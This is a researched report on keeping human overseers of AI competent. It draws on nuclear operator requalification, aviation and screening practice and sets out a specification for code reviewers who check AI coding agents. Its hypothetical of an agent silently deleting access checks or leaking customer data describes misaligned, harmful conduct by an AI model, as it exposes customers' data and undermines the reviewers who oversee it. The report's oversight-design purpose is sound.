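Histories of reactor operator training usually start with the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An instrument reading led the operators to believe the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the operators' training may have been adequate for normal running but had included too little on serious accidents.

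American plants already had requalification programmes when Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act in 1982. The act directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules on simulator training, operating tests on simulators and examinations run by the NRC itself. The rules, issued in 1987, required operators to pass an NRC examination during each six-year licence, in addition to their employers' tests.

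The NRC stopped conducting that examination in 1994. *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) gives the agency's reasons. NRC examiners were largely repeating work that the plants already did. In a 1991 pilot, NRC and plant examiners marked the same crews independently and reached matching results. The agency also believed that weaknesses in a plant's training programme generally caused poor operator performance, and that inspecting programmes would expose these weaknesses sooner than examining individual operators. It expected the change to save the NRC about $1.45 million a year and the plants a further $1.24 million.

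Of the 42 comments the NRC received, 36 supported the change. One supporter, an industry representative, said plants had commonly reshuffled their crews for the examination, grouping people whose licences were about to expire. The NRC had therefore been testing some crews that did not normally work together.

Vermont and Illinois were among the objectors. Vermont pointed out that the NRC had discovered an unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant because it ran its own examination. Illinois doubted that plants would maintain the quality of their training without a periodic independent test, and proposed keeping one every six years alongside the inspections. The NRC replied that inspectors would also have found the problems at Vermont Yankee, because they would observe tests and mark some of the papers in parallel.

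Illinois had the stronger argument about incentives. An employer that both trains and examines its operators has a reason to set an easy test, because every operator who fails comes off the rota. Parallel marking reveals lenient grading, and the inspectors' limits on flawed questions make it harder to set an easy test. Both safeguards depend on how much time the inspectors have.

### Britain judges the employer

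Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites, with conditions attached, rather than individual operators. It states in *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022) that it neither assesses staff directly nor authorises the engineers at the reactor's controls. Condition 10 of the site licence requires adequate arrangements for training everyone whose work may affect safety. Condition 12 requires that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" do such work, and that the employer formally appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations where appropriate.

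An employer in Britain decides how often to re-examine its reactor operators and must justify the choice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects it to consider how much safety depends on the task, how rarely people perform it, and how easily they lose the ability. The regulator also warns that habits and short cuts can add to the effects of forgetting, so even people who do a task often may need retesting. The same reasoning applies to code reviewers.

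According to ONR's guide *Licence Condition 12*, updated in January 2026, inspectors may check that an authorised person's letter of appointment is still in date, then walk round the plant with that person and ask them to explain their role. They compare the answer with the written job description. If ONR notifies the employer that an authorised person is unfit, the employer must stop that person from acting in the role.

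The consequences of failing a test are less automatic in Britain. ONR's *Licence Condition 10* tells inspectors to look for a "risk-based approach" to deciding whether someone who has failed part of their training can carry on working. The employer might restrict them to certain duties, and should question whether they suit the role if they keep failing. This flexibility makes sense for a large site with many kinds of work, but it also gives a short-staffed manager more room to be lenient.

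The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, whose members agree common reference levels for reactor safety, expects control-room operators to spend at least five days a year on a simulator, as ONR notes. ONR itself regards full-scale control-room simulators as essential for power reactors. The American rule sets no minimum time, but it lists the faults operators must practise, which the European expectation does not. A list seems the better model for AI overseers, since they could easily spend five days on practice that never includes the error the safety case depends on them to catch.

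### Lighter rules and fewer inspections in 2026

Nuclear News reported in March 2026 that the NRC had finalised Part 53, a new set of rules intended mainly for advanced reactors. Plants licensed under the older rules keep the timetable described above, which was still in force in August 2026.

Part 53 moves some way towards the British approach. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, the plant proposes its own examination methods and pass criteria for the NRC to approve. Every operator must take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months, with no separate yearly operating test. Part 53 also drops the fixed number of shifts. Instead, the plant writes a programme, also subject to NRC approval, to ensure that its operators work often enough to stay proficient and familiar with the state of the plant, and to restore their proficiency if they don't.

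Part 53 gives plants more freedom in how they keep operators competent, but it is stricter than the older text about operators who fail the examination. Anyone who fails or doesn't complete it must come off licensed duties until they have finished any necessary remedial training and passed a retake. The plant must also promptly send the NRC a summary of every operator's result.

Some plants may qualify for even lighter licensing. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that Part 53 creates a class of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities" and allows "generally licensed" operators. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, without an individual application. These plants are meant to limit the consequences of an accident without anyone having to act. The older rules already relax requirements, to a lesser degree, for research and other non-power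 reactors, whose operators need only four hours at work each quarter and six supervised hours after a lapse.

The principle is relevant to the software company, which claims that its reviewers stop 1.8 harmful changes a month. If its safety case showed instead that harmful changes could not reach customers whatever the reviewers did, the company would have little reason to qualify them so strictly.

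The NRC has also reduced its checking of the older plants. In March 2026 its commissioners approved changes to the inspection programme. Together with savings from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, these cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), lists a narrower inspection of operator requalification among the changes. Under the previous procedure, inspectors averaged about 82 hours a year on operators' performance and requalification at a typical site.

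According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners also approved new criteria for deciding which problems are more than minor. The 20 percent limit on failures is one of the tests used to decide this, so it may have changed.

The NRC justified the cuts partly by pointing to the industry's improved performance since 2000. That is a reasonable basis for moving inspectors to where the problems are, but it also resembles the incentive in Gan and Gan's model, where an organisation with a reliable system sees less reason to pay for human skill. The operators' obligations have not shrunk, but the NRC now does less of the inspection it has relied on since 1994 to check that employers' examinations are sound.

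### How much evidence there is that it works

The best figures come from the years when the NRC examined operators itself. The pass rate for operators rose from 83 to 91 percent by 1991, and the rate for plant programmes rose from 81 to 90 percent. The NRC failed programmes in 10 of its first 79 evaluations and in 6 of the next 120. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in failure rates about one time in twenty.

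Operators may have become better at running reactors, or they and their trainers may have learned what the NRC's examiners asked. The agency also reported that the plants' testing materials had improved, which fits either explanation. The pass rates don't show which explanation is right, because the examination is the only measure of skill in the comparison.

The examiners' findings at the failed programmes are more persuasive. Two-thirds of those programmes had significant problems with emergency procedures. Some plants had never given their operators challenging simulator scenarios, and some had revised the procedures without retraining the operators. These serious gaps remained until someone from outside tested the operators. This is good evidence that examinations can expose missing training, but it does not show that a two-year cycle is short enough to prevent skill decay.

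In the *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2011), NRC staff assume that operators' performance in the plant can be inferred from their performance in requalification examinations, much as engineers judge equipment partly by testing it regularly. The comparison is plausible but inexact because operators, unlike pumps, know when they are being tested. An operator in a simulator expects something to go wrong, whereas the reviewer who has seen only correct code for five months is much less likely to expect an error.

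The failure thresholds have a similarly modest basis. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) states that they rest on "expert judgement". When more than 40 percent fail, the plant receives an extra inspection and a "white" finding, the second-lowest of four grades of seriousness. The NRC chose 40 percent because it is double the 20 percent threshold. It also says operating experience has shown that the thresholds work well, but gives no figures.

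Two cases in which examination security was breached reveal little about the value of examinations, because serious emergencies are so rare that a plant full of poorly tested operators could run for years without an incident. In the most serious case the NRC describes, several breaches affected most or all of a plant's operators. Inspectors found no evidence that the breaches had led to errors in the plant or that the operators would have failed an honest test, but they still gave the plant a white finding. In a milder case, a plant had reused too many questions. Inspectors concluded that the reuse had made no difference, because scores on the repeated parts were similar to scores on other examinations without repeats.

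Simulator research could help, but the example ONR cites is about the form of the test. Researchers in Stockholm compared tests built around particular faults with tests of the underlying abilities, and ONR mentions only "perceived benefits" from testing abilities.

The NRC cited no controlled comparison, in which similar operators follow different schedules and then take the same test, either when it argued for the 1994 change or when it explained the thresholds in 2025. The case for the regime therefore rests on sound reasoning, long use and the defects that examiners have found. Comparing Britain with the United States would not substitute for a controlled comparison, because their reactors and employers differ in too many other ways.

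A plant could measure how quickly skills fade without leaving anyone untrained. It could randomly choose which of two faults each crew rehearses in spring and which in autumn, then test every crew on both in winter without warning. If crews did worse on the fault they had rehearsed in spring, the difference would show how much of the skill had faded in the extra six months. The software company can do the same with two kinds of seeded error, at far lower cost than a reactor simulator, and use the result to set its own retraining interval. Until it does, a two-year cycle borrowed from the NRC would be a guess, and probably too long for people whose AI system may change several times in that period.

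## Writing down what the overseer must be able to do

A company has to decide which abilities its training must preserve before it can choose a retraining interval. "Reviews code competently" is too vague to practise or to test. Nuclear employers turn a job title into a list of testable abilities through the systematic approach to training, in which they analyse the job, base training and tests on that analysis, and check that both work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the approach, and ONR expects British nuclear sites to follow it. The IAEA defines competence as the ability to use skills and knowledge to do a job "to an established standard", so someone has to write that standard down.

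The approach has six phases: job analysis, competence requirements, training needs, design and delivery of the training, assessment, and evaluation. ONR's case for it, like the case for the American examinations, is based on long use rather than controlled comparisons. The approach is attractive for the software company because it forces people to connect what they teach with the claims in the safety case.

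### Working back from the claim

The company claims that its reviewers catch 90 percent of harmful changes. ONR expects an employer to show how it turns a claim like this into competence requirements and how it confirms that people meet them. To do so, the company must first settle four things.

Whoever writes the requirement has to replace "harmful" with a list of error classes, each described precisely enough that two people would sort the same example the same way. Past incidents are the obvious source for the list. For new facilities with no incident history, ONR suggests relying more on expert judgement, simulation and desk-top exercises, which would also suit a company that has only just adopted coding agents.

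The company also has to list the evidence a reviewer can see, because nobody can spot a deleted access check from a summary that doesn't mention it. The list should include the evidence still available when the company's AI scanner fails, since the company depends on its reviewers most then.

The time available for each review can be calculated from the workload. Ten reviewers sharing 2,000 changes a month read 200 each, or about 10 per working day. If reviewing takes up half of an eight-hour day, each change gets 24 minutes. The company would learn little about its own team from a catch rate measured on people who took an hour per change.

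Finally, a reviewer who finds a harmful change needs the authority to stop it, including when a release is due that afternoon.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar list in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their framework came from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. For monitoring to succeed, they argue, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For an intervention to succeed, the overseer must be able to act, and a workable action must exist. Training mostly improves noticing and interpreting. If the information is missing or the reviewer can't block a release, the company has to change its software or its rules.

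### What reviewers actually do

Job analysis breaks the role into tasks. For complex mental work, a list of steps may not be enough, so ONR's guidance recommends adding cognitive task analysis, which examines the thinking a task demands. In code review, an analyst might sit beside a good reviewer and ask what made them open a second file.

The analysis should describe the job as people do it, which may differ from the procedure. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervised coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits on agents beforehand, planned the work with them, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly.

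Developers discussed review the most, and they had developed four shortcuts for it: trusting the agent's plan, trusting passed tests (both mentioned earlier), skimming the output for anything that looked wrong, and trusting the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One developer had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month before. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". A company that required reviewers to read every line would have recorded that as a proper review.

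Other developers were stricter. One read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Corrections add to the reading, since an agent asked to fix one thing may alter others, so some developers felt they had to reread the whole change.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary when the volume of work is unmanageable, which seems fair to the developers. But their interviews, held in July and August 2025, didn't measure how many errors anyone caught, so they can't show which shortcuts are safe. The company has to judge that for each class of error. For example, a passed test is good evidence of invoice privacy only if the test tries to open another customer's invoice.

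The overseer's job is also changing. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that developers hand review to other agents more than any other supervisory task. Some read the code themselves only after several rounds of agent review, reasoning that "agents and humans catch different types of errors". The errors that reach them are the ones the agents missed, so the company should draw its error classes from what gets past its automated review rather than from a general textbook on secure programming.

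### From a list of tasks to a trained reviewer

Next, the company writes down the competence each task requires. Some of the competence is technical, such as working out which parts of the program can reach a piece of customer data. ONR also counts less tangible abilities, including decision-making and the willingness to challenge. A reviewer who recognises a harmful change but gives way to an impatient colleague lacks part of the required competence.

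A person's training needs are the gap between these requirements and what they can already do. An employer may excuse an experienced person from part of the training, but ONR expects that person to be assessed to the same or an equivalent standard. For example, a senior developer at the software company could skip the course but would still take the test.

ONR advises employers designing the training to give most attention to tasks that carry significant safety claims, are complex, or are rare. Catching a harmful change meets all three criteria. For rare tasks, ONR also suggests considering training "just in time", shortly before people need it. That would help if the company planned to switch its scanner off for a week, but harmful changes normally come without notice.

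An assessment has to be valid, meaning that it reasonably indicates how the person will perform on the job. It should also be as objective as possible, and reliable enough to give the same result if repeated. ONR prefers assessors who did not deliver the training. A quiz on security terms could be objective and reliable but useless to the software company, because it doesn't require anyone to find an error.

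Evaluation means checking whether the training carries over to the workplace. ONR warns about simulator training that teaches people to operate the simulator but not the plant. If reviewers pass their tests but harmful changes still reach customers, the tests may be unrealistic or the list of error classes may be incomplete. The company should also compare results across the team, because having more reviewers adds little protection if they all miss the same kind of error. ONR calls a weakness shared by several people a "fault line" in the organisation.

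### Experts in the work or experts in AI failure

Job analysis shows what the overseer must do, but the software company still has to decide whom to appoint. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual candidates: domain experts, who know the underlying work well enough to judge whether an output is right, and oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. For the company, these are experienced developers and people who specialise in how coding agents go wrong.

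The argument for domain experts is that AI mistakes often look normal. The code that exposes everyone's invoices may be tidy, well explained and faithful to the agent's plan. Only someone who knows that the deleted lines protected customers can tell that it is wrong. The case of the developer who approved unfamiliar Go code shows that without this kind of knowledge, even an experienced person who reads everything can approve a mistake.

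Domain experts may also lose their skills or have little interest in monitoring, and knowing the work doesn't automatically give them a good way to check it. Faas and colleagues gave experts in computer science and psychology 82 AI-marked test answers and 20 minutes to find marking errors, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on the AI's weak points or on borderline answers. Almost no one could have checked every answer well in that time, and these findings are participants' impressions rather than measured catch rates. Still, the experts could have used some training in where to look.

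Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers increasingly need technical knowledge of how AI models behave and fail, especially where several AI systems interact. Specialists would bring that knowledge. They would also see failures from many teams, so they would gain more experience than a developer who sees one harmful change every five months.

The choice of overseer depends on how an error can be detected. A specialist can notice an agent that keeps repeating itself, runs for an unusually long time or starts doing things nobody asked for. If the error shows only when someone compares the result with what the program should do, the overseer has to know the program. Neither group of researchers compared the two kinds of overseer, so this is a judgement based on what the errors look like.

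For harmful code changes, developers are the better choice, with extra training in how agents fail, but a specialist could still contribute. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs and leads to retraining or redesign. (They add a third layer for enforcing regulations and contracts.) The company's developers could decide on each change while a specialist looks for a common cause in a month of rejected changes.

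Dividing the work can leave gaps in responsibility, as the researchers found when they applied their framework to an AI hiring system with two designated overseers. The company should name the one person whose decision releases or blocks a change.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has three main provisions on overseers' competence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote one of them and postponed the other two.

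| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and users of AI systems generally | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with the systems | 2 February 2025, with the present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design them so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
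| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

The new Article 4 is weaker than the old one. Organisations previously had to do what they could to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must support its development but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers explained that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones.

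That sentence does not limit Article 26, whose wording the amendment did not change. AI literacy is a general understanding of AI, while the overseer of a high-risk system must have the competence that the particular job needs. For example, someone who understands how language models work can still miss a deleted access check.

The European Commission can limit how Article 14 applies to products for which product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This power does not cover Article 26. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

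None of the three articles sets a minimum amount of practice, a test, a pass mark or an interval for retesting. One can reasonably read Article 26 as a continuing duty, since an overseer whose skill has faded no longer has the necessary competence. But an organisation that never tests its overseers wouldn't know if it was breaking the rule, and a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. Gaube and colleagues likewise note that it is hard to turn the legal requirements for oversight into testable criteria.

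Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to the software company, because writing invoicing software is not one of the listed high-risk uses. The company needs a specification mainly because its safety case depends on the reviewers.

### Standards are still in draft

Technical standards could fill in the details, but they are late, and the EU gave their delay as one reason for changing the Act. The draft European standard on human oversight appeared in August 2026 as part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body, and public comments closed on 7 October. According to DIN, the draft contains requirements and guidance primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore aimed more at the companies that supply AI systems than at those that only use them and employ the overseers.

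The international bodies ISO and IEC are working on *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which is meant for all types of organisation. It reached the public draft stage in November 2025, and the German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. ISO and IEC have also registered a project on requirements for teams of people and machines, which was at an early stage when they listed it and would cover organisations that use AI in their daily operations. A company that waits for these documents before deciding what its reviewers must be able to do could wait a long time and might still have to decide for itself.

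### A specification for the code reviewers

The specification below fits on one page. The error classes are illustrative, and a real company would take them from its own incidents.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim it supports | Reviewers catch 90 percent of harmful changes in the three classes below and wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of harmless changes |
| Class 1: lost access check | The change lets one customer see or alter another customer's data |
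| Class 2: destructive operation | The change deletes or overwrites customer records that the company cannot restore |
| Class 3: leaked data | The change sends passwords or customer data to a log or outside service that should not receive them |
| Evidence if the scanner fails | Added and deleted lines; the complete files before and after; a search of the whole program; the agent's instructions; a list of other changes from the past two weeks |
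| Insufficient evidence | The agent's own plan or summary; passed tests, unless the reviewer has confirmed that they cover the error |
| Time limit | 20 minutes per change |
| Authority | The reviewer can reject a change and pause the agent's other releases; only a second qualified reviewer can overturn this |
| Pass standard | With the scanner off and within the time limit, the reviewer catches at least 90 percent of seeded errors in each class and wrongly flags no more than 5 percent of harmless changes |
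| What counts as a catch | The reviewer identifies the faulty part of the change and explains the harm |
| Outside the role | Flaws inside ready-made components whose code the reviewers cannot read |

Ten changes at 20 minutes each take 200 of the 240 minutes available per day, which leaves 40 minutes for rereading corrected changes. If reviewers can't reach the pass standard in 20 minutes, raising the written time limit won't help, and the company needs more reviewers or fewer changes.

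Without the list of recent changes, a reviewer might approve the deletion of an access check because they don't know that the other copy was removed on Tuesday. The reviewer also needs to be able to pause an agent, because one that has removed one access check may have removed others.

The pass standard applies to each class separately because an average can hide a serious weakness. If three classes have equal numbers of errors, a reviewer who catches every error in two of them and 70 percent in the third averages 90 percent, but misses nearly a third of one kind of harm.

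Companies commonly write a requirement such as "reviewers complete the secure-coding course every year". This requires only attendance, so a team that misses every flaw can still meet it. The operators at Longford had also completed their training. A better requirement describes what the reviewer must do: "Given a change that removes an access check, and with the scanner off, the reviewer rejects it within 20 minutes and explains which customers' data it exposes." The course may be a good way to teach this skill, but it belongs in the training plan.

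The opposite fault is a requirement that sounds demanding but is impossible to meet, such as "reviewers catch all security flaws". No amount of practice will help a reviewer find a flaw in a component that another company supplies in a form people can't read. Suppose one harmful change in five has a flaw of this kind. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the others catch only 72 percent overall, and 0.56 harmful changes reach customers each month instead of the 0.2 in the safety case.

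The company can find such cases before they enter the specification by giving its best reviewers examples of each class, with the same evidence and no time limit. If none of them can find the error, the company should supply better evidence or assign that class to another safeguard. It must then also rewrite the safety case, where it currently claims that reviewers catch 90 percent of every kind of harmful change.

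## Choosing practice that keeps the skill alive

The specification requires reviewers to find three kinds of harmful change with the scanner off. In ordinary work, each reviewer encounters a harmful change only about once every five months, so the company has to supply most of the practice itself. It has five main options.

| Method | How it should preserve skill | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
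|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve some live changes for unaided review | Reviewers keep doing the whole task | Slower reviews | Nearly every change is harmless, so reviewers rarely find anything |
| Rotate between weeks with and without the scanner | Reviewers get used to working alone again | Slower reviews and more scheduling | Managers cancel the unaided weeks when work piles up |
| Record a verdict before seeing the scanner's | Reviewers have to form their own judgement | Much of the time the scanner saves | Reviewers click "harmless" and wait for the scanner |
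| Simulated changes with feedback | Reviewers meet many errors and learn which ones they missed | Time to write the exercises and do them | The exercises stop resembling real errors |
| A refresher just before a rare task | Reviewers revive a fading skill when they need it | A short session each time | Harmful changes arrive without notice |

### Working unaided on live changes

If the company reserves one change in ten for unaided review, each reviewer reads 20 such changes a month. About one change in a thousand is harmful, so a reviewer would come across a harmful one about once every four years. The work keeps people familiar with the code and used to reading it closely, but it gives them almost no practice at recognising a missing access check.

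The company can reserve live changes without exposing customers to more risk if it runs the scanner after the reviewer has decided but before the change goes out.

Rotation provides the same amount of unaided work in longer blocks. With ten reviewers, one could work without the scanner each week, reading about 50 changes. A full week gives people time to stop relying on the scanner and shows the company how badly the first few unaided reviews go. Mitchell and colleagues call for rotation policies to protect overseers' attention and procedures to preserve their knowledge of the work.

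The colonoscopy studies offer mixed evidence for both methods. Doctors who split their time between aided and unaided work showed no decline in Japan but a rapid decline in Poland, so a company can't assume that regular unaided work is enough.

Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the scanner's guards against deference. It could also serve as practice, since every disagreement prompts someone to find out who was right. But if the reviewer and the scanner both miss an error, nobody learns from it. A high rate of correct verdicts also doesn't show that a reviewer is making an effort, because one who entered "harmless" every time would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Asking reviewers to note what they checked makes verdicts entered without examining the case more tedious to produce and easier to spot.

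Research on AI and programming skill has so far focused more on learning than on retention. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how people learned a programming library, and the effect varied with how they used the assistant. This is relevant to training new reviewers, but it doesn't show which kind of practice would keep an experienced reviewer able to find errors.

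### How aviation encouraged practice without counting it

Aviation has relied on live practice for years. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce the skills pilots need to fly by hand. It encouraged airlines to let pilots practise both in training and on ordinary flights, for example when the workload was low.

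Three years later, government auditors visited nine airlines to examine FAA oversight. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its advice had led to more manual flying. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flight time. The auditors expected opportunities for manual flying to shrink further because new flight procedures depended on automation.

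They also found a gap in training for monitoring, the part of a pilot's job that most resembles AI oversight. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring, beyond listening for the announcements pilots make to each other. Industry experts suggested the more direct method of measuring whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the planned path.

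One American rule does require recent practice. Gan and Gan note that an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Airlines can easily count these, but a pilot can meet the requirement and still leave the autopilot on for most of every flight. An equivalent rule for code reviewers would set a minimum number of approved changes, which they could reach without ever working unaided.

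Since the audit, the advice has become more detailed. In May 2017, the FAA issued a second alert urging airlines to encourage manual flying and to let crews judge when it was safe (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights and says that every pilot should be fully capable of it. That guidance is not binding, but a rule the FAA published in 2013 set a binding 2019 deadline for new airline training in manual flying and monitoring. However, the auditors had already pointed out that the rule did not require airlines to evaluate how well pilots monitored.

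European airlines still differed widely in 2025 in how much they let pilots fly by hand. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), some required full automation except during takeoff and landing. Others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practice on passenger flights. It asks airlines to check their flight data for any loss of precision when pilots fly by hand, and to adjust their policies accordingly. Its recommendations are voluntary too, because it judged that the concern did not warrant a mandatory directive.

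Flight data can show whether manual practice makes flights less precise, but an airline also needs to know how much practice each pilot gets. The software company can find out how much its reviewers get from its log of reviews done with and without the scanner. It should set a minimum number of unaided reviews and check the log every month. If it only encourages reviewers to work unaided when they have time, it won't know how much practice they get, which was the FAA's problem with pilots in 2016.

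### Mammography counts cases, but AI changes which ones

Breast screening, unlike manual flying, has long had minimum practice requirements. In the United States, a doctor must have read at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years to keep interpreting them. Britain's screening programme expects its readers to examine images from about 5,000 women a year. These minimums rest on the assumption that reading enough ordinary cases also provides enough practice at finding cancer.

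A large Swedish trial shows how AI can undermine that assumption. Normally, two radiologists read every examination. In the trial, AI scored each examination for risk, and the riskiest went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. This cut the reading workload by 44 percent, which works out to about 1,120 readings for every 1,000 women screened instead of 2,000.

The same cut would take someone who reads 8,000 examinations a year down to 4,480, below the British minimum. A clinic could restore each reader's volume by employing fewer readers, but it would then have fewer people to call on if the AI failed.

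The mix of cases changes as well. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 women have cancer and the AI sends all five to two readers. The radiologists would still do 10 readings of images that show cancer, but out of 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, so they would see cancer more often per reading. However, those images would come with the AI's warning attached. The radiologists would get little practice at finding cancers that the AI had rated as low risk, where their independent judgement matters most.

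The workload figure shows that a minimum volume is a poor measure of practice once AI decides which cases each person sees, so the software company should also count how many errors of each class a reviewer has had the chance to find. The figure can't show whether the radiologists became better or worse at reading without AI.

### What a half-hour refresher can do

Live work can't supply enough errors, so the company has to create some. It then has to decide whether reviewers should practise on them, take tests, or work through exercises on paper. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared these approaches in three experiments with 240 engineering students.

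The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which meant setting valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes. In the first experiment, the 13 steps never varied. In the second, the final steps depended on the plant's temperatures. In the third, students had to carry out two sequences at once. Training took two hours in the first week, and most students had a refresher of about 30 minutes in the second week. In the third week, all of them had to start the plant without help.

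The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups. The practice group started the plant four times with the manual available. The test group had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. A third group put steps in order, filled in gaps and looked for errors in a written procedure, without operating the plant. The last group had no refresher.

The table shows the share of possible mistakes each group made in the third week. It excludes 14 students who had not reached the required standard in training.

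| Refresher | Fixed steps | Steps that depend on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Across the three experiments, students who had practised made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had taken the test. The number of mistakes did not differ significantly between students who had taken the test and those who had done the written exercises. This was surprising given the "testing effect", the finding that recalling material helps people remember it better than studying it again. Frank and Kluge report colleagues' suggestion that the effect may be weaker for tasks that keep changing while people do them.

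The comparison is slightly biased towards practice, because the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once. Some of the practice group's advantage may come from the extra attempts or from using the manual. In two of the three experiments, the test group did about as well as the practice group on another measure, the amount of gas the plant produced. Frank and Kluge conclude that there is no single best method and that a test may be the most worthwhile because it takes less time. That reason is weak, since both refreshers took about half an hour in their experiments.

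The written exercises did worst in the experiment where students had to respond to changing conditions. Students who had done them produced less than 1 litre of purified gas on average, compared with 106 litres for those who had practised and 160 for those who had taken the test. Every student in the analysis had produced at least 100 litres in training. This is a reason for code reviewers to be wary of refreshers that consist of slides and a quiz, even if they score well on the quiz.

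Even practice did not fully preserve the skill. The practice groups made between 13 and 24 percent of possible mistakes at the end of training, and more in the third week. The experiments support practising the real task, but the students were beginners who took the final test only a couple of weeks after training, so the results don't show how often experienced reviewers need to practise.

A company could use the same kind of session just before a planned scanner shutdown. *What should I do now?* describes two trials of short refreshers in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people practised teamwork skills on the job and used them more by the end. Both trials are small, but they suggest that brief sessions can work outside a university laboratory. Such sessions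 would not help a reviewer who unexpectedly meets a harmful change months later.

### Practice with feedback

Medicine has the strongest evidence for simulated practice with feedback. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) combined 14 studies of 633 medical students and doctors. The training used deliberate practice, in which learners attempt a well-defined task of suitable difficulty, receive measurements and feedback, correct their mistakes and try again. Many programmes let learners take as long as they needed to reach a set standard.

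Simulation with deliberate practice did better in all 14 studies. The combined effect was a correlation of 0.71, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. The researchers consider that large. Ten studies compared it with traditional clinical training. The other four compared learners with their own earlier performance, which makes a benefit much easier to show.

Most of the studies covered procedures such as keyhole surgery or inserting a catheter. McGaghie and colleagues caution that their results don't cover judgement under pressure, medical decision-making or awareness of the situation, all of which matter to an overseer. Two studies come closer to code review, because they taught people to recognise abnormal heart sounds. All 14 measured how well people acquired a skill, so they can't show how long it lasts.

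The method still suits the software company, because the company can use simulated changes to give reviewers the feedback they don't get from live work. A reviewer who misses a deleted access check should see which line mattered and whose data its deletion would have exposed, then try another change with the same fault in different code.

Gan and Gan caution that a company has to check, for each task, whether its exercises cover the range of cases in routine work. If all the exercises come from last year's incidents, reviewers will get better at finding last year's errors. The company should add new errors as its agents change, and hide them in changes of ordinary length with ordinary explanations.

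### Letting reviewers see the scanner fail

Warning people that an automated aid makes mistakes has much less effect than letting them experience one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a response.

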